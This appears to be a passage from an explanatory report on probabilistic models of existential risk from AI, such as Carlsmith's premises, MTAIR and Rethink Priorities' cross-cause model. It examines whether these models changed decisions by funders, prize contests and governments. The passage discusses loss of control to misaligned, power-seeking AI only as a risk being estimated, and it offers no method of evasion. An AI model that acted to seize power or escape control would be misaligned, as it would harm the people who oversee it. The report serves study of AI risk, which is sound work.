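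The first allocation gave 46 percent to animal welfare, and a reader questioned whether this made sense if AI is about to transform the world. The model already discounted non-AI work by 40 percent to account for that possibility. The team said it based this figure on its own judgement and informal conversations with several people, including some at AI companies. Raising the discount to 90 percent barely increased AI's share, because long shots still scored poorly under the cautious worldviews and each fund still had diminishing returns. The ranking therefore depends less on beliefs about AI than a reader might expect, and more on how willing a donor is to fund long shots.

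### What these models take from Carlsmith

Of the three degrees of reuse, the cross-cause models reach the loosest at most. The table compares them with the other calculations discussed here.

| Model | How the risk enters | Reuse of Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cause model, 2023 | A yearly extinction probability set by the user | None by default; his total, if a user enters it |
| Duffy's twelve projects, 2023 | Basis points removed per $1 billion | None |
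| Muñoz Morán's value of the future | An extinction probability for each period | None |
| Cross-cause model, 2026 | AI's share of total extinction risk | No steps; at most a total |

Alexandrie and Eden (2023) take an economic approach in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, using standard population models to dispute the view that preventing extinction must be the top priority for anyone who gives future people equal weight. They consider extinction in general and need no account of how AI would cause it, so their analysis is even further from Carlsmith's premises.

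Carlsmith's total can serve as a check on models that don't use it. Duffy's eleventh project removes an expected 567 basis points of risk, or 5.67 percentage points, for every $1 billion. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate put the entire risk from power-seeking AI at 5 percent, so anyone who accepted it would have to rule the project out for AI. Duffy had already marked the project as implausible because it goes far beyond what even optimistic researchers expect.

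## Whether the models changed decisions

Rethink Priorities wants donors to act on its cross-cause model, and Bates and the MTAIR team also hoped to guide funders and policymakers. The best evidence that a model changed a decision is a statement by the decision-maker that it changed their probability estimate or their plan. A grant or plan that cites the model is weaker evidence, because people often add citations after they have decided. A change of course soon after publication is the weakest, because something else may have caused it. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after Bates's survey, so ChatGPT is a more obvious explanation than the survey if a funder rethought AI risk in early 2023.

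A decision-maker can also revise a probability estimate without changing a decision. Bates thought that a 1.6 percent risk would justify most of the work that a 10 percent risk would, so a funder convinced by the essay might keep making the same grants. Funders rarely publish their deliberations, so the lack of a public statement is weak evidence that a model had no influence. The Future Fund, for example, told entrants to its prize competition that it would not explain why it had or hadn't engaged with a particular essay.

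### A prize for changing a funder's mind

That competition was designed to produce the strongest kind of evidence. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, published the probabilities behind its approach to AI and offered money to anyone whose analysis changed them by enough. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Question | Position | Thresholds for $500,000 | Thresholds for $1.5 million |
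|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15 | 7 or 35 | below 3 or above 75 |
| AGI by 2043 | 20 | 10 or 45 | below 3 or above 75 |
| AGI by 2100 | 60 | 30 | none |

The probabilities were Beckstead's own and not necessarily the whole team's. Beckstead set the thresholds far apart because large changes would have clearer consequences for the fund's work. Beckstead also said the fund would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars if it learned its assumptions were wrong.

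The announcement is also good evidence that Carlsmith's premises mattered to a funder. Beckstead was "pretty sympathetic" to Carlsmith's analysis, found the probabilities reasonable and the total perhaps somewhat low, and expected to change his view if someone showed that the premises' probabilities should be much higher or lower. But he did not say what the 15 percent estimate would have been without the report, which may have changed that estimate or given a clear structure to a view he already held.

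Carlsmith's probabilities for premises 2 to 6 multiply to 7.9 percent, which is roughly his answer to the fund's first question. If an entrant had persuaded the fund to adopt his numbers, its estimate would have been within a percentage point of the threshold for a $500,000 prize.

One reader thought the prize rewarded the wrong kind of discovery. The reader argued that moving the fund's risk estimate from 15 to 1.5 percent would be very hard, but that a tenfold change in its estimate of how much money alignment would take might be much easier to achieve and would affect the value of its grants just as much. The organisers replied that they had started with something they could judge fairly cleanly. As a result, an entrant could show the fund how to spend its money better and still win none of the largest prizes.

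The fund never paid the prizes because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, about six weeks before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note saying that the prizes would very probably go unpaid. Bates's estimate of 1.6 percent was below the 3 percent threshold, so the essay would have earned $1.5 million if it had convinced the fund. The only known reaction from inside the organisation came from the FTX Foundation employee, speaking privately, who disputed Bates's choice of average.

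### Open Philanthropy's contest

Beckstead's note encouraged entrants to take their work to Open Philanthropy, which had decided to run its own contest. *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2022) appeared ten days after the bankruptcy. The contest opened in March 2023 with six prizes totaling $225,000, about a seventh of the Future Fund's largest single award.

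Entrants could address the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, whose answers to the second question ranged from about 5 to 50 percent. Open Philanthropy said an essay could inform a judge by changing their central estimate, changing the shape of their probability distribution, or clarifying a concept well enough to show what research to do next. Changes in belief counted for two thirds of the score.

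Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, asked for a broader panel because judges who share a worldview may mistake its assumptions for good arguments. The organisers replied that they wanted to update their own thinking, and that an outsider would find that thinking hard to represent. Outside judges would have better tested whether the essays were correct, but only insiders could report whether the essays had changed their minds.

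Bates wrote two essays that qualified, the survey-based one from 2022 and one about the race between catastrophe and alignment. The first won a third prize of $25,000. The second won nothing, but the rules allowed each entrant only one prize, so this is weak evidence of what the judges thought of it.

The prize shows that the judges found the survey essay useful, but not that any of them lowered an estimate. Open Philanthropy had promised six prizes whether or not anyone's probabilities changed, whereas the Future Fund's largest awards required probabilities to change by a stated amount. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays. In some cases they liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. The announcement gave no updated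 range to compare with the original 5 to 50 percent.

Most of the winners were sceptical of AI risk, and readers asked whether Open Philanthropy had become less worried. The organiser replied that nobody should assume the winning essays had changed the views of the judges as a group very much. The contest had sought the best challenges to those views, so sceptical winners were to be expected. This is the most direct public statement about the contest's influence, and it suggests the influence was small. It does not rule out a larger effect on one judge, or a change in what somebody chose to research.

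Open Philanthropy gave its highest praise to a different kind of work, a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and AI specialists discussed their forecasts. It awarded the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for the tournament and called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The superforecasters and specialists still disagreed about the risk afterwards.

Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists Bates among the recipients in its grant record *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023). That grant rewarded an essay, and a later grant for research on containing misaligned AI that cited Bates's argument would be much better evidence of influence on funding.

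### What became of MTAIR

In an essay signed Froolow, Bates advised against repeating the 2022 survey because the MTAIR project would do it much better, and suggested using the survey's numbers until the project gave a definitive view. By the 2023 essay on timing, Bates believed that MTAIR was "sadly defunct" after the collapse of FTX.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, published by three modellers in August 2023, still described its work as part of MTAIR, though it did not include the planned expert interviews. One of the three, Sammy Martin, now lists MTAIR among his former projects. The team had hoped that funders or governments would use the map for planning. The project's clearest later use is Meyer's thesis, which may help other researchers but is not evidence of that kind of use.

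Some readers of the 2023 article hoped the model would win over sceptics. One suggested that it might settle a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether the economist Tyler Cowen would agree that somebody had built an "actual mathematical model" of existential risk from AI. Someone replied in defence of the model but conceded that mathematics could cover only some of its steps. They argued that technical models could inform estimates of the arrival of APS systems, but that judging whether such a system could cause a disaster was more like judging the chance of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which analysts do with wargames and expert judgement.

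### Donations that follow a model

The evidence that the cross-cause model influenced decisions is much stronger, though the model uses none of Carlsmith's premises. In 2023 Rethink Priorities called the first version "an inadequate tool for definitive comparisons", but its successor now determines where donations go. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the fund's first distribution in 2026 divided more than $700,000 as the model recommended.

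The model clearly determined how the fund divided this money. How much it changed the donors' giving is less clear, because that depends on what they would otherwise have done. Using the fund would have been a large change for a donor who had planned to give everything to AI safety, but a very small one for a donor who already split donations in much the same way. Rethink Priorities both built the model and runs the fund, so the payout is not evidence that the model persuaded an independent funder.

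The sums are small too. The model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, and the whole first round came to about a third of one step. Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, one of the funds the model can recommend, paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations in the nine months to September 2025.

Rethink Priorities has kept changing the model since its launch in May 2026. The launch announcement described nine ways of combining different moral views, and the current methodology describes six. Users can now also enter a multiplier for each fund to allow for AI making the fund's work more effective as well as less effective. One reader worried that the researchers might be biased because many had backgrounds in animal welfare, and thought this mattered more now that donors' money was involved. Rethink Priorities replied that it publishes its inputs so that critics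 can point to particular mistakes. After the first payout, a reader questioned the estimate for hen welfare, and the team found that it had entered the upper end of a range as 22 hens per dollar instead of 29.

### The oil platforms off California

The Analytica modellers cited a precedent for settling a dispute with a model. Henrion (2015) explains in *Rigs to Reefs* that the leases for 27 oil and gas platforms off southern California require the owners to remove them completely. The alternative was to cut off the top of each platform and leave the rest as an artificial reef. According to the modellers, nearly all the organisations involved came to agree on one plan, which became law.

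Other accounts support a more modest version. The Ocean Science Trust, which managed the study, finished it in June 2010 and says that legislators altered the bill to reflect some of its main findings. Henrion and colleagues (2015) claim only that the results "played a role" in the decision. Both accounts come from people who worked on the project, but an altered bill is fairly strong evidence because anyone can compare the specific change with the findings.

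Not everyone agreed, and the law did not settle what would happen to any platform. Hecht (2010), a lawyer writing that autumn, described opponents who doubted the environmental benefits and feared the long-term effects of leaving such massive structures in the sea. He explained that the law authorised the state to *consider* partial removal. Lumina's *From controversy to consensus* gave 2015 as the expected start of the first decommissioning. After the law passed, the US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) was still planning to compare full removal, partial removal and leaving the platforms in place, and The Log's *Decommissioning California's oil platforms* described their future as undecided.

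Even so, the platform model had advantages that the AI models lack. It compared a short list of options for a decision the state had to make, and it estimated their effects on measurable things such as costs, fish production and air pollution. Carlsmith's chain and the 2023 Analytica model estimate the probability of a catastrophe but do not compare actions that might prevent it, so two people who agree on 5 percent can still disagree about whether to ban, regulate or subsidise the technology.

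The disagreements were also of different kinds. Henrion and colleagues found that the preferred option depended much more on people's priorities, especially how strictly they wanted to enforce the leases, than on uncertainty about outcomes. A model can help there by showing that people with different priorities would choose the same option. Carlsmith's reviewers mostly agree that losing control of the future would be terrible but disagree about whether it will happen, and engineers can't measure the difficulty of alignment the way they can estimate the cost of removing a platform.

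Partial removal of the platforms also saves money, which the parties could share. Lumina reports that almost all of them supported the plan once it included an ocean conservation fund. An agreement to slow AI development would impose large costs on companies that expect to profit from AI, and a lower probability of catastrophe is much harder to divide than a cash saving.

### Governments, companies and funders since 2025

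Public examples of a government or an AI company acting on an estimate from one of these models are hard to find. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, may have reached further. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios. This doesn't show that it affected a decision, but no premise-based model is known to have received as much attention from someone so senior. Daniel Kokotajlo, among the most pessimistic of Carlsmith's reviewers, co-wrote the scenario. In July 2026 he and five co-authors followed it with proposals that a government could choose between: slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

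Some funders explain their AI grants without starting from an estimate of total risk. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to fill two gaps. One gap was that regulators have the authority to test advanced AI models but lack the means to test for the right risks or compare results between companies. The US and UK government testing institutes and the EU's AI Office are small teams that need outside expertise.

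A choice like this one shares some features with the platform decision, including a known budget and a few named agencies. Carlsmith's fourth premise is relevant because better tests might stop a company from deploying a misaligned system. To help Founders Pledge choose between grants, a modeller would have to estimate how often the tests would catch such a system and how often the company would then hold it back.
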